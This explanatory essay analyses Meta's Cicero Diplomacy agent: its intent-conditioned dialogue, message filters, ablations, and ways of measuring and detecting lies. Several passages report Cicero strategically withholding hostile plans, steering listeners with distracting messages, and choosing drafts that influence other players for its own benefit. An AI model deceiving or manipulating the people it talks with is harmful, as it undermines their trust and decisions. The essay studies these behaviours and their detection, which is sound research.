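Moves are only part of what people negotiate about. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) presents a taxonomy of tactics in which discussing plans and goals for a move is just one entry. Much of the talk in a long-term alliance uses the other tactics, such as reassurance or blame.

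Cicero's planner related dialogue only to the current turn's moves, although Meta AI wrote in its announcement that Cicero can work out that it will need a certain player's support later in the game and then craft a strategy to win that person's favour. Cicero may still have built useful alliances, since the people it imitates do so, but the planner was not choosing messages for that purpose.

### Earlier ways of separating strategy from wording

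Well before Cicero, researchers had tried to separate what an agent says from how it says it. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected the Craigslist bargaining conversations that CHAI later used and built an agent from three parts. Hand-written rules turn each incoming message into a short code called a *coarse dialogue act*. For instance, "How about 150?" becomes propose(150) if it is the first price anyone has mentioned. A small network then chooses the act to reply with, such as counter(245). Finally, a retrieval program finds a sentence that a person wrote for a similar act in a similar context and fills in the new price.

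The team trained some agents to imitate people and others for reward, in each case with one version that chose words and another that chose acts. At the end of each chat, the human partner rated how reasonable and human the agent's behaviour was, from 1 to 5. These are the results for agents rewarded for a good price:

| Agent | Human-likeness | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 91% |
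| Imitation, choosing words | 3.0 | 75% |
| Imitation, choosing acts | 3.3 | 84% |
| Reward, choosing words | 1.7 | 31% |
| Reward, choosing acts | 2.8 | 22% |
| Imitated acts with hand-written pricing rules | 3.6 | 75% |

Reward training badly degraded the language of the agent that chose words, and three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. The agent that chose acts stayed much more readable, although the comparison favours it in two ways. People had written all its sentences, so reward training could not make them ungrammatical. Reward training also left out the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed in to protect the language.

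Using acts did not stop the reward-trained agent from becoming too stubborn for people. Like Lewis and colleagues' agents, it had practised against an imitation model that usually gave in. Because people can read the acts, He and colleagues could correct this by hand. They kept a model of which act people choose next but added a rule to split the difference when making a counter-offer. That version was the most human-like of their agents and got better prices than the people did.

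Unlike Cicero's intents, dialogue acts include "inquire", so an agent can learn when to ask a question. When the team rewarded agents for long conversations, questions made up 42.4% of what the act-based agent wrote as a buyer, compared with 30.2% for other models. But an act doesn't specify the content of a question or an answer. The act "inform" is the same whether the seller says the television works or that it is broken, so the retrieval program has to use the context to find a suitable reply.

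*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) came closer to Cicero's definition of an intent. It used the game with books, hats and balls, and trained a network to assign each message a code. The network learned its own codes, 50 for each set of items, to predict the next message and the deal the players would make if the conversation stopped there. Messages with different wording but the same effect could therefore share a code. Cicero's intents likewise describe what will happen if nobody says anything more, with moves in place of a deal. Lewis later worked on Cicero.

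The agent writes a message by choosing a code and then turning it into words. Before reward training, it averaged 6.75 points against a model that wrote word by word, while that model averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. During reward training, Yarats and Lewis updated only the part of the agent that chooses the code. They report that rewards rose substantially and the language stayed human-like.

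The part that turned codes into words received the earlier messages but not the agent's item values, so the code was its only source of information about the agent's goals. Cicero's dialogue model can rely less on its intent, because the board and the conversations alone are often enough to produce a plausible message. Removing the board is hardly an option, though, because the conversation-only model made many more errors about the position.

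A practical drawback of the codes is that nobody can read them. To find out what code 17 means, a researcher has to look at the messages it produces and guess. Cicero's intents, by contrast, are ordinary Diplomacy orders, so a researcher can compare them with a message or with the move Cicero finally plays.

Some recent work uses a single large language model for both strategy and wording. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game without a separate planner. After negotiating, the model writes a private summary. It is instructed to state its intentions for the turn, including the moves it has agreed to and whether it plans to carry them out. It also rates each relationship on a scale from enemy to ally. The model then chooses its orders from this summary instead of the full conversation.

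Cicero chooses moves first and then writes messages based on them. Here the model writes a summary of its intents after the messages, so the summary can guide its orders but not the messages it has already sent. The summary can include things that Cicero's intents leave out, such as long-term goals or a decision to break a promise. However, it is only text that the model has written about itself, and the instructions alone cannot guarantee that the orders will match it.

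## Checking messages before they are sent

The dialogue model's messages do not always match the intents it is given. Experts judged that about 7% of unfiltered messages written with intents contradicted the plan and 13% contradicted the position. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at those rates about 9 messages per game would have contradicted its plan and about 16 would have contradicted the position, though ordinary turns may produce fewer errors.

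*AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of such errors from a smaller Diplomacy dialogue model playing against itself. In one, England offers support into Sweden that it cannot give. In another, Russia tells Italy it should have taken Marseilles, which Italy already holds. Experienced players judged 12% of the model's messages to be nonsense.

A bad message can do lasting damage. The recipient may ask Cicero to explain it, which can lead to more mistakes, or may look for another ally. The dialogue model also imitates its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes the next more likely. Cicero therefore runs each message through several filters before sending it and writes another if a filter rejects it.

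### Sixteen classifiers trained on damaged messages

The first filter looks for nonsense. Training a classifier to recognise nonsense takes many examples, and experts need a long time to label them because they have to follow the whole game. Bakhtin and colleagues instead produced bad messages automatically, mostly by damaging ones that people had written:

| How the program made a bad example | Mistake it imitates |
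|---|---|
| Replace the name of a country or region with another | Wrong player or place |
| Delete one to three messages from the conversation before a real reply | Reply that does not follow |
| Blank out half the words and let a model fill the gaps without the board or conversation | Plausible but wrong details |
| Let a model write a message from a short piece of the conversation | Message that ignores the position |
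| Let that model finish a sentence such as "I moved to the English Channel because" | Bad reason for a move |
| Fill gaps in messages that contain numbers | Miscounted armies or centres |
| Fill gaps in messages with words such as "can't" | Wrong negation |

The team trained 16 classifiers to distinguish real messages from bad ones. The classifiers differ in the type of damage in the bad messages they were trained on, the random seed and how much of the game they receive as input. Twelve also receive the intent. Each classifier estimates the probability that a draft is nonsense, and the system rejects the draft if any estimate exceeds that classifier's threshold.

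The team set the thresholds by trying random combinations on 1,448 messages from development games, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. The chosen combination rejected 90.2% of the nonsense (the filter's *recall*) and 63.19% of all messages. By those figures, it rejected about 314 nonsensical messages and 601 sensible ones, more than half of the sensible messages. Nonsense made up 24% of the messages before filtering and about 6% of those that passed.

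Since 36.81% of drafts pass, Cicero needs an average of 2.72 drafts (1/0.3681) per accepted message. The team could tolerate many false alarms because rejecting a good draft wastes a little time, while accepting a bad one can lose Cicero an ally. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 52.78% of drafts, so Cicero needed about 2.1 drafts per accepted message.

No single classifier rejected more than 20% of drafts in those games. If the 16 classifiers had made independent decisions, together they would have rejected about 86%, which means many of them were rejecting the same drafts. The classifier trained on swapped country names rejected only 0.8%.

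On 362 messages the team had kept out of the tuning, the ensemble caught 83% of the nonsense, or about 80 of 96 messages. This is a fairer estimate than the 90.2% from the tuning set, because the thresholds were chosen to do well on that set.

Detecting nonsense in Diplomacy messages is hard even with expert labels. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,710 labelled messages and tested it on 588 others. It caught 51 of the 70 nonsensical messages but also rejected about 151 sensible ones. Their alternative replaces the separate classifier with the dialogue model's own estimate of how likely the recipient is to answer with something like "I can't do that", much as Cicero's lie score uses the probability of a complaint. A search program found 2,805 useful replies of this kind, and with them the method caught 36 of the 70. Of the messages it rejected, 29% were nonsense, compared with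 25% for the trained classifier.

Cicero's classifiers compare its messages with human ones, so they are poorly suited to catching mistakes that people also often make. In one test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army into Venice, then later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Both messages passed the filters. Italy, played by one of the researchers, objected that the move had been Cicero's idea.

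### The risk of bland messages

A detailed plan for four units is more likely to contain a mistake than a message such as "ok", so a strict filter could leave Cicero with only short, vague messages. A filter that rejects any message containing an improbable word has this problem, probably because the names of particular regions are harder to predict than ordinary words.

Bakhtin and colleagues checked whether filtering favored short, vague messages. For each classifier and a range of thresholds, they measured the median length of the messages that passed and the share that mentioned a number or something from the game, such as "fleet" or "London". They compared these figures at different levels of recall. Filtering by word probability made the remaining messages shorter and less specific. Most classifiers trained on filled-in gaps had neither effect, even when they caught most of the nonsense.

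The full ensemble reduced median message length by 7.3%, or by 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so the loss of detail seems small. Even a perfect filter would likely lower the median somewhat if nonsensical messages tend to be longer than sensible ones. But length and place names are only rough measures of how informative a message is. "I could help you around Bulgaria at some point" is longer than "I'll support Greece to Bulgaria" and also mentions Bulgaria, but it commits Austria to much less.

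Simulated games provide no evidence that the classifiers help Cicero win. Cicero scored 35.8% without the classifiers and 32.0% with them against six imitation agents, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. Since those agents respond mainly to the number of messages, removing a filter that delays messages could easily raise Cicero's score. The team did not report a test against people with the classifiers switched off.

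### Messages that contradict the plan

The second filter compares a draft with Cicero's own planned move. A model that predicts moves from conversations estimates the probability of that move twice, once with the conversation as it stands and once with the draft added. If the draft makes the planned move noticeably less likely, the filter rejects it. In symbols, with *a* for the planned move, *D* for the conversation and *m* for the draft, it rejects *m* when

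P(a | D, m) − P(a | D) < −0.005.

Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans to attack Greece, and the model gives this attack a probability of 10%. A draft message that promises support to Italy might lower the probability to 2%, in which case the filter rejects it. A draft that asks "What are you thinking this turn?" might leave the probability at 10% and pass. The filter therefore checks whether a message is consistent with the plan, but does not require it to reveal anything about the plan.

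The team chose the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Experts found that 20 of them contradicted their intents. The filter caught 65% of these and rejected 24% of the others:

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the intent | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Does not contradict it | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

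Only 13 of the 251 messages the filter rejected, or about 5%, contradicted the intent. This share, the filter's *precision*, is low mainly because contradictions were rare. The filter still cut their rate by more than half, from 2.0% of all messages to 0.9% of those that passed. At 128 messages per game, contradictions would fall from about 2.5 per game to 1.2.

The main article describes the 24% as a share of all messages, but the supplement describes it as a share of "other messages", meaning those without a contradiction. The article's definition would give 243 rejections instead of 251, which hardly changes the precision or the share of contradictions that pass.

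A larger uncertainty is that the sample contained only 20 contradictions, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The estimate may be too high because the team chose the threshold using the same messages. The results also depend on how many messages contradict the plan before filtering. If 7% did, as in the expert ratings, and the filter worked equally well, its precision would be about 17%, but about 3.4% of the messages that passed would still contradict the plan.

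A Diplomacy expert also reviewed the filter in five games that Cicero played against itself. Most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but the expert called the bad ones poor dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the remaining dialogue was better. The expert found no case where the filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero. In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of drafts.

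The test covers only Cicero's own move on the current turn, so it would not catch the reversal about Venice, which concerned Italy's move. It also does not check promises about next year or claims about other players.

The check may also miss lies about surprise attacks, which are the attacks a player would most want to lie about. If the threshold applies to the raw probability of an attack, as the description suggests, the check rejects a draft only if the draft lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point. When the model gives an attack only a 0.4% chance beforehand, no draft can lower it that far, so even an outright lie would pass.

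### Choosing drafts by their effect on the listener

The team added a third filter to keep messages from revealing Cicero's hostile plans to their targets. It estimates how much each draft would help or hurt Cicero:

1. The dialogue model writes eight drafts.
2. For each draft, the program adds the draft to the conversation and asks the imitation model what the recipient would probably do.
3. It runs piKL, the planning algorithm that balances human habits against each player's interests, to refine that prediction.
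4. It calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero plays its planned move against the predicted one.

If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter discards the three worst and picks one of the other five at random. The first threshold is about 5% of an average score. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply to about 15% of messages.

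For example, suppose Cicero is Italy and plans to attack Serbia. It expects to score 0.20 if Austria leaves Serbia undefended and 0.14 if Austria defends it. Before the message, the conversation suggests a 10% chance of an Italian attack. Four of the eight drafts might have these effects:

| Draft to Austria | Predicted chance of Italian attack | Predicted chance Austria defends | Cicero's expected score |
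|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving on Serbia this turn" | 60% | 90% | 0.146 |
| "What are you thinking this turn?" | 10% | 50% | 0.170 |
| "I'd watch Russia in Galicia" | 10% | 30% | 0.182 |
| "I'll support you in Serbia" | 2% | 10% | 0.194 |

The value filter is likely to remove the honest warning. It would keep the false promise, which has the highest score, but the intent filter rejects the promise because it makes the planned attack look less likely. The question and the remark about Russia can pass both filters. The remark draws Austria's attention away from Serbia, even if it is true.

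Together, the two filters therefore favour omission and distraction over both candour and outright lies. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, told Popular Science in *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the team was removing "the most extreme forms of deception", but that Cicero would still "strategically leave out information", such as its plan to attack the person it was writing to. According to Brown, early versions deceived people more openly and did poorly, and Cicero played much better after the team added filters to make it lie less. The article gives no figures for the improvement.

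The value filter does more than prevent leaks. Bakhtin and colleagues write that it chooses messages to "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". This is often harmless. If Cicero needs Austrian support, the filter favours a clear request over small talk, and both countries may gain. But the filter makes the same calculation whether or not Austria benefits.

The team kept reward out of the dialogue model's training, but the value filter scores drafts with a value function trained by self-play. Messages with higher expected reward are therefore more likely to reach people, even though the dialogue model never changes.

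The filter puts fairly weak selection pressure on Cicero's messages. Each of the five surviving drafts has a one-in-five chance of being sent, compared with one in eight without the filter, so the filter can make a type of message at most 1.6 times as common. A message with a 1% probability could rise to 1.6%, whereas it could rise to almost 8% if Cicero always sent the best of eight drafts. The team discarded only the worst drafts because it wanted to prevent large blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

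Running piKL also makes the filter less likely to favor some kinds of manipulation. An extravagant promise may change the imitation model's prediction, but piKL gives less weight to a move that would be bad for Austria, so the promise gains Cicero less. The program also assumes that Austria knows Cicero's plan only from the conversation. As with Cicero's choice of moves, the filter does not penalize a misleading message for the trust Cicero may lose later.

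To test the filter, experts compared messages it had kept with messages it had discarded, in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is better than chance. The experts judged only which message was better play, so the comparison doesn't show how many leaks the filter prevented or how often it removed a message for being candid.

In Diplomacy, this kind of influence affects only plans in a board game, but the researchers note that similar methods could help teach someone a skill or defraud them. They call for more research before anyone uses the methods in the real world.

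### Keyword rules and ungrounded talk

The remaining filters are simple rules. The team counted how often each one rejected a draft in a sample of 1,330 from Cicero's first 15 league games:

| Rule | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|
| Too short | 133 (10.0%) |
| Exact repeat of a message already sent that turn | 51 (3.8%) |
| Formatting problems, web addresses, names and similar | 14 (1.1%) |
| Words about things outside the game | 10 (0.8%) |
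| Offensive or rude language | 4 (0.3%) |

The length rule rejects a message of fewer than 20 characters if it is the first to that player in the turn, or if the previous one was also that short. It is meant to stop one dull message from leading to another, but it can also reject useful messages such as "I'll support you." (17 characters).

Standard filters for offensive language work badly in Diplomacy, where "Let's attack France" is a normal message. The team started from an existing list of offensive words and added insults from the human games. They also prompted the dialogue model with openings such as "He's such a..." after an aggressive message, and blocked the common insults it produced.

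The rule about things outside the game blocks roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". People who play online often chat about their lives, their other games and problems with the website, so the dialogue model learned to do the same, but Cicero has no information about these things. In one example that Shi and colleagues collected, Austria apologises to Italy because "the webpage keeps sending duplicate messages", although it had not sent any duplicates.

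Earlier Diplomacy agents could not make this kind of mistake if they negotiated in DAIDE, which *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes as a structured syntax for proposing moves and alliances. Cicero can discuss anything because it writes in free English, but its intents cover only moves. An excuse about the website is consistent with every possible plan, so the intent filter has no basis for rejecting it. The value filter might even favour it if an apology makes the recipient more cooperative.

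A word list is a crude way to detect false statements. It blocks any sentence containing "internet", even a true one, and misses invented stories that use other words. There were therefore probably more ungrounded drafts than the 10 that were rejected, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages with grounding errors still reached players.

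## Testing whether messages depend on the plan

A message can pass all of Cicero's filters and still be unrelated to Cicero's plan, so finding out whether the plan affected the message requires other tests.

### Changing only the intent

Bakhtin and colleagues show what happens when only the intent changes, in a position from early in a game with Cicero playing England. They gave it three intents, and under each one it wrote to three other players:

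| England's intent | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Belgium with French and German support, and Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
| Take Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea | Asks what the plan for Belgium is | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
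| Take Norway and support France into Belgium | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks the same question about Norway, in the same words |

England's messages to France change with its plan, as they should. England asks for help when it wants to take Belgium itself and offers help when it wants France to take Belgium. When its plan doesn't involve Belgium, England asks France an open question.

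England sends Russia the same message under the second and third intents: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" Only the second intent includes a hostile move into the Barents Sea, which England mentions to Germany but not to Russia, so Russia cannot tell from the question whether an attack is coming. The first intent produced a different message to Russia, so England's messages to Russia do depend on its intent, but here they do not depend on whether it plans to attack, which matters most to Russia.

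This example has one position and one message per case, so it illustrates the control but doesn't measure how reliable it is. Because the dialogue model's word choice is partly random, two drafts written from the same intent would also differ. A fuller test would generate many messages per intent in many positions and ask a judge to match each message to its intent. With three intents, a judge who guesses is right a third of the time, so a higher score would show that the messages contain some information about the plan. The expert ratings of Cicero's messages are the closest published evidence, but they compared a model that received intents with one that did not, and did not test the effect of swapping one intent for another.

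The substitute intents also have to be plausible. If a researcher gave the model an intent in which England abandons London, the resulting message might be strange only because no human game contained such a plan. The planner's list of candidate moves would be a sensible source of alternatives.

### Consistent messages that carry no information

Suppose Austria is equally likely to plan to support Italy or to attack it, and can send Italy either "I'll support you into Bulgaria" or "ok, sounds good". The first message contradicts a plan to attack, while the second is consistent with both plans.

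*Mutual information* measures how much a message reduces the listener's uncertainty about the plan, on average. For plans *z* and messages *m*, it is

I = Σ p(z, m) log₂ [p(z, m) / (p(z) p(m))].

The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle an even choice between two plans. Five versions of Austria would score as follows:

| When planning support, Austria sends | When planning an attack, Austria sends | Messages consistent with plan | Mutual information |
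|---|---|---|---|
| "ok" | "ok" | 100% | 0 bits |
| Promise | Promise | 50% | 0 bits |
| Promise | "ok" | 100% | 1 bit |
| Promise | Promise 20%, "ok" 80% | 90% | 0.61 bits |
| "ok" | Promise | 50% | 1 bit |

In the first row, "ok" has a probability of 1 whatever the plan. Each p(z, m) therefore equals p(z) p(m), and the logarithm of 1 is zero. In the fourth row, Austria plans support and promises it 50% of the time, plans an attack and promises support 10% of the time, and plans an attack and writes "ok" 40% of the time. Promises make up 60% of its messages, so the sum is

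0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.37 − 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.61.

A test of plan consistency would therefore rank the Austria that always writes "ok" above the one that sometimes lies, although Italy learns nothing from the first and a good deal from the second. Mutual information, by contrast, does not penalize deception. The last Austria, which promises support only before it attacks, gets the maximum score, although a listener who did not know this habit would be deceived.

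In free English, a researcher can't calculate these probabilities by counting, because almost every message is unique. If 1,000 messages each occur once, the counts make every message look like a perfect sign of its sender's plan, even if the messages are random. Instead, the researcher can use a language model to compute the probability of a message Cicero wrote under the intent Cicero had and under the alternatives. If a message has a probability of one in a million under the support intent and one in 100 million under the attack intent, a listener who started at 50% should be 99% sure of support after reading it. If "ok, sounds good" is equally likely under both, the listener stays at 50%. Averaging over many messages gives the mutual information.

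The published perplexities allow a rough calculation of this kind for the human messages. Adding intents to the model lowered perplexity from 7.94 to 7.70, a gain of log₂(7.94/7.70), or about 0.04 bits per word or part of a word, and about 0.9 bits over a message of 20 words. This figure probably overestimates how much information people's plans and messages shared, because the intent labels came from a model that had already read the messages. It is also weak evidence about the messages Cicero wrote in play.

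Plans and messages can also be related simply because both depend on the board. If Turkey is attacking Austria, Austria is likely to write warmly to Italy and to support Italy, even if Austria's dialogue model never receives the plan. Pooling messages from many positions would count this relationship as information about the plan. Comparing intents within a single position avoids this error by holding the board fixed.

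### When words and moves match by accident

The same problem arises in research on how agents develop their own signals. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two conditions for communication. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if other agents' messages change its behaviour.

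Their agents play a very small game. Each round has a new table of random payoffs, which both agents can see. The agents take turns sending one symbol from a small set, then choose actions simultaneously. The agents' interests only partly overlap, and each agent trains to maximize its own reward.

The team measured signalling with *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. This measure was well above its level for random messages, and in the smallest game one agent clearly signalled its next action. From the records, the agents appeared to have learned to announce their moves.

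The team then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. Nothing an agent sent could now affect anyone. These are the speaker consistency scores, which use natural logarithms, so the maximum with two actions is 0.69:

| Actions per agent | Normal training | Messages scrambled | Message output left untrained | Separate networks for messages and actions |
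|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Scrambling made no clear difference, so usefulness cannot explain why the messages matched the actions. They matched because the network produces both from the same inner layers. As the network learns to choose actions, these layers learn to sort situations by the action each one calls for. Messages therefore tend to vary with the coming action even if the part that produces them has random settings. Most of the relationship disappeared when messages and actions came from separate networks.

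Lowe and colleagues expect that messages could come to match actions wherever the two share layers. Cicero's dialogue model and move planner are separate networks, so its messages can't come to match its moves in this way. A single language model that writes both messages and orders uses the same layers for both, so a correlation between them would be weaker evidence that the messages have any effect.

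### Measuring the listener

Measuring the mutual information between one agent's message and the *other* agent's action can miss listening altogether if the researcher pools all the rounds. Suppose Austria always announces its move truthfully and Italy always makes the best reply. In some positions the best reply to "I'm moving to Bulgaria" is to help, and in others it is to defend. Over many games, Italy might help and defend equally often after every message. The mutual information would then be zero, even though Italy used every message it received.

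Lowe and colleagues avoid this with a measure called the *causal influence of communication*. For each test round, the program:

1. fixes everything the listener can observe except the message;
2. substitutes each possible message in turn and records the probabilities of the listener's actions;
3. weights each message by how likely the speaker was to send it, and computes the mutual information between message and action within that round.

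It then averages over rounds. For example, suppose Austria promises support with 60% probability and otherwise writes "ok". If Italy attacks Bulgaria 90% of the time after the promise and 40% of the time after "ok", the influence is about 0.21 bits. If Italy attacks 70% of the time after either message, the influence is zero.

On the scale the team used for its results, the minimum score, which means a message had no effect, is the logarithm of the number of symbols instead of zero. With two actions and four symbols, the average score was 1.408 and the minimum was 1.386. With eight actions, both were 2.303. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of the two-action games and nearly all of the eight-action games, so the agents were almost entirely ignoring each other's messages.

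The messages contained information that the agents already had. When the team trained another network to predict an agent's action, the network did almost as well without the message as with it, because the payoff table already showed what the agent would probably choose. This often happens in Diplomacy too. If Austria announces its only sensible move, the message matches its plan, but Italy could have worked out the move from the board.

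Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing for communication by switching the messages off after training. Neural networks often perform badly on unfamiliar input, so an agent that always received messages in training may play worse without them even if it learned nothing from them. Replacing the messages with other plausible ones is a safer control.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a similar test of Cicero as a listener. They took a position in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce, and varied only England's reply. Cicero's orders changed with the reply. The same test is harder with human listeners, because nobody can replay a turn with the same person and a different message. A researcher could instead choose at random between two acceptable drafts in many games and compare what the recipients did. Cicero already makes such a choice, since its value filter keeps five of eight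 drafts and it sends one of those at random, but the Cicero paper does not analyse the recipients' responses.

### Orders before and after talking

Cicero's league games offer a less direct test of whether talk affected play. The team's comparison of Cicero's orders with those it would have given before anyone spoke covered several kinds of support. All figures are averages per game over 40 games:

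| Orders | Support orders for other players' units | Of these, support for a move | Support that matched the move | Support that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, start of turn | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The last two columns also include support the player received from others. Diplodocus-High would have given the most support but matched the fewest moves, so the number of support orders is a poor sign of coordination.

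Over all 40 games, talking raised the number of matched supports from 83 to 104, and the number that changed an outcome from 44 to 59. Cicero's planner is partly random, so rerunning it would change the orders slightly even if nobody had spoken, but this would not make them fit other players' moves better. Each turn's messages are therefore the likely cause of the increases. The start-of-turn orders already reflect earlier conversations, so the comparison probably understates dialogue's contribution over a whole game. Bakhtin and colleagues do not give standard errors for these counts.

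The comparison mainly concerns how the messages Cicero receives affect its orders. It replaces Cicero's orders and leaves the other players' unchanged, so it can't show how many human players changed their moves because of something Cicero wrote.

To test whether a message changed the recipient's plan, a researcher needs to know what the recipient planned before the conversation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a study of 24 games between Cicero and people, human players entered their planned orders before each turn's negotiation, and the software logged Cicero's intents. The study counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not planned it beforehand. By this measure, people succeeded with 21.1% of their suggestions to other people, and Cicero with 10.9% of its suggestions to people. Cicero was harder to persuade, adopting 8.6% of the suggestions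 from people and 7.0% of those from other copies of Cicero.

These rates depend on a program that extracts suggested moves from English. In a check, 81% of the cases it identified as persuasion were real, and it found 72% of all real cases. The measure also lacks a baseline for how often players switch to a move for their own reasons. If Italy planned to hold in Greece, noticed a better attack on Bulgaria, and then received a message proposing that attack, the measure would count Italy as persuaded.

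### Why winning is a poor test

Cicero averaged 25.8% in its 40 league games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. That is a strong result, but it combines tactics with talk, and the team did not enter a silent Cicero for comparison. They could only remove parts of the dialogue system in simulated games. In each game below, a single agent played against six copies of another:

| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
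|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| The same, without intents | 52.0% | not tested |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero sending none and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending about four times as many messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
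| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

Against imitation agents, Cicero loses more than half its score if it stays silent, and an imitation agent loses nearly all of its score. But Bakhtin and colleagues found that scores correlated almost perfectly with the number of messages, whatever the messages said, and removing intents did not measurably lower scores.

Researchers judging the dialogue by score alone would have concluded that intents and nonsense filters were useless and that the best improvement was to send messages more often. An agent trained on reward in these games would also have had an incentive to send messages more often.

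Sending more messages works less well against copies of Cicero. Against six of them, quadrupling the messages made little difference, and the imitation agent scored under 5% however much it wrote. Even against these opponents, a Cicero without intents or filters scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among seven players. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of one or two points. Cicero did lose nearly four points when it neither sent nor read messages, which suggests that dialogue helped, but the result does not show whether sending or reading was responsible.

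*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested whether message content had an effect in 180 games, each among seven Ciceros. In each game, three could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three sent their normal messages. In another third, only messages about moves and other game actions got through. In the rest, each message was replaced by a random one from an old game with the same sending power, receiving power and year, much like the scrambled messages in Lowe's experiment.

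The condition limited to messages about the game did best of the three, adding an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. An average player holds about five centres, so the interval is consistent with a modest benefit. The set-up may also have limited the effect of talking, because most of the players in each game were silent.

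In the human study, Cicero agents won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. Yet their suggestions persuaded people only half as often as suggestions from other people did. Good tactics can apparently make up for unpersuasive messages, so a high win rate cannot show that the messages were good.

### Detecting lies from outside

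A player in a real game cannot read an opponent's intent or rerun the conversation. Detecting lies from transcripts requires example messages labeled by someone who knows whether they are true. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) provides such messages from 12 Diplomacy games. Players marked each message as true or false when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The sender's label reflects their intent at the time, so a later change of mind does not count as a lie.

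In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, about 5%. They sorted the lies by keyword, and only 286 contained words such as "support", "move" or "attack". More than half fell into none of their categories. The sorting is crude, but it suggests that checking promises against orders would miss most of what players themselves consider lies.

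Their own detector looks for offers that are too good to be true. A parser first turns a message into the orders it proposes for the recipient and promises for the sender. The detector then uses Cicero's value function to compare what would happen if each player did or did not follow the proposal. For a proposal from player *j* to player *i*, let â be the proposed moves and *a* the moves each would otherwise be likely to make. The three values are

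- bait: u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest;
- switch: u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise;
- edge: u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), what a dishonest sender gains when the recipient accepts.

Suppose Austria offers to support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria. Italy would otherwise hold in Greece, and Austria might attack Greece instead of helping. Italy's expected score is 0.20 if both follow the proposal, 0.16 if Italy holds and Austria keeps its word, and 0.11 if Italy moves and Austria attacks. The bait is therefore 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, and the switch is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09. If attacking is worth 0.21 to Austria when Italy leaves and 0.15 when Italy stays, the edge is 0.06. All three are large compared with an average score of 0.143, so Italy has reason to be careful.

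The detector has no access to Austria's plan. It estimates how attractive a betrayal would be, so it can't distinguish an honest ally in a tempting position from a dishonest one. To improve on this, a small neural network combines the three values with a numerical summary of the message's wording, and learns from labelled messages which combinations tend to indicate a lie.

The team tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies:

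| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Values and wording | 95% | 24% |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 96% | 30% |
| Earlier network from Peskov and colleagues | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message is deceptive | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether promises match Cicero's predicted orders | 15% | 7% |

Llama 3.1 is a small language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. When asked directly, it labelled 45.5% of the messages as lies. Only about 10% of the messages it labelled as lies actually were, barely better than the 8% that random labelling would achieve. It often treated any difference between a message and Cicero's predicted orders as deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A test of one small model from 2024 doesn't show what current language models could do.

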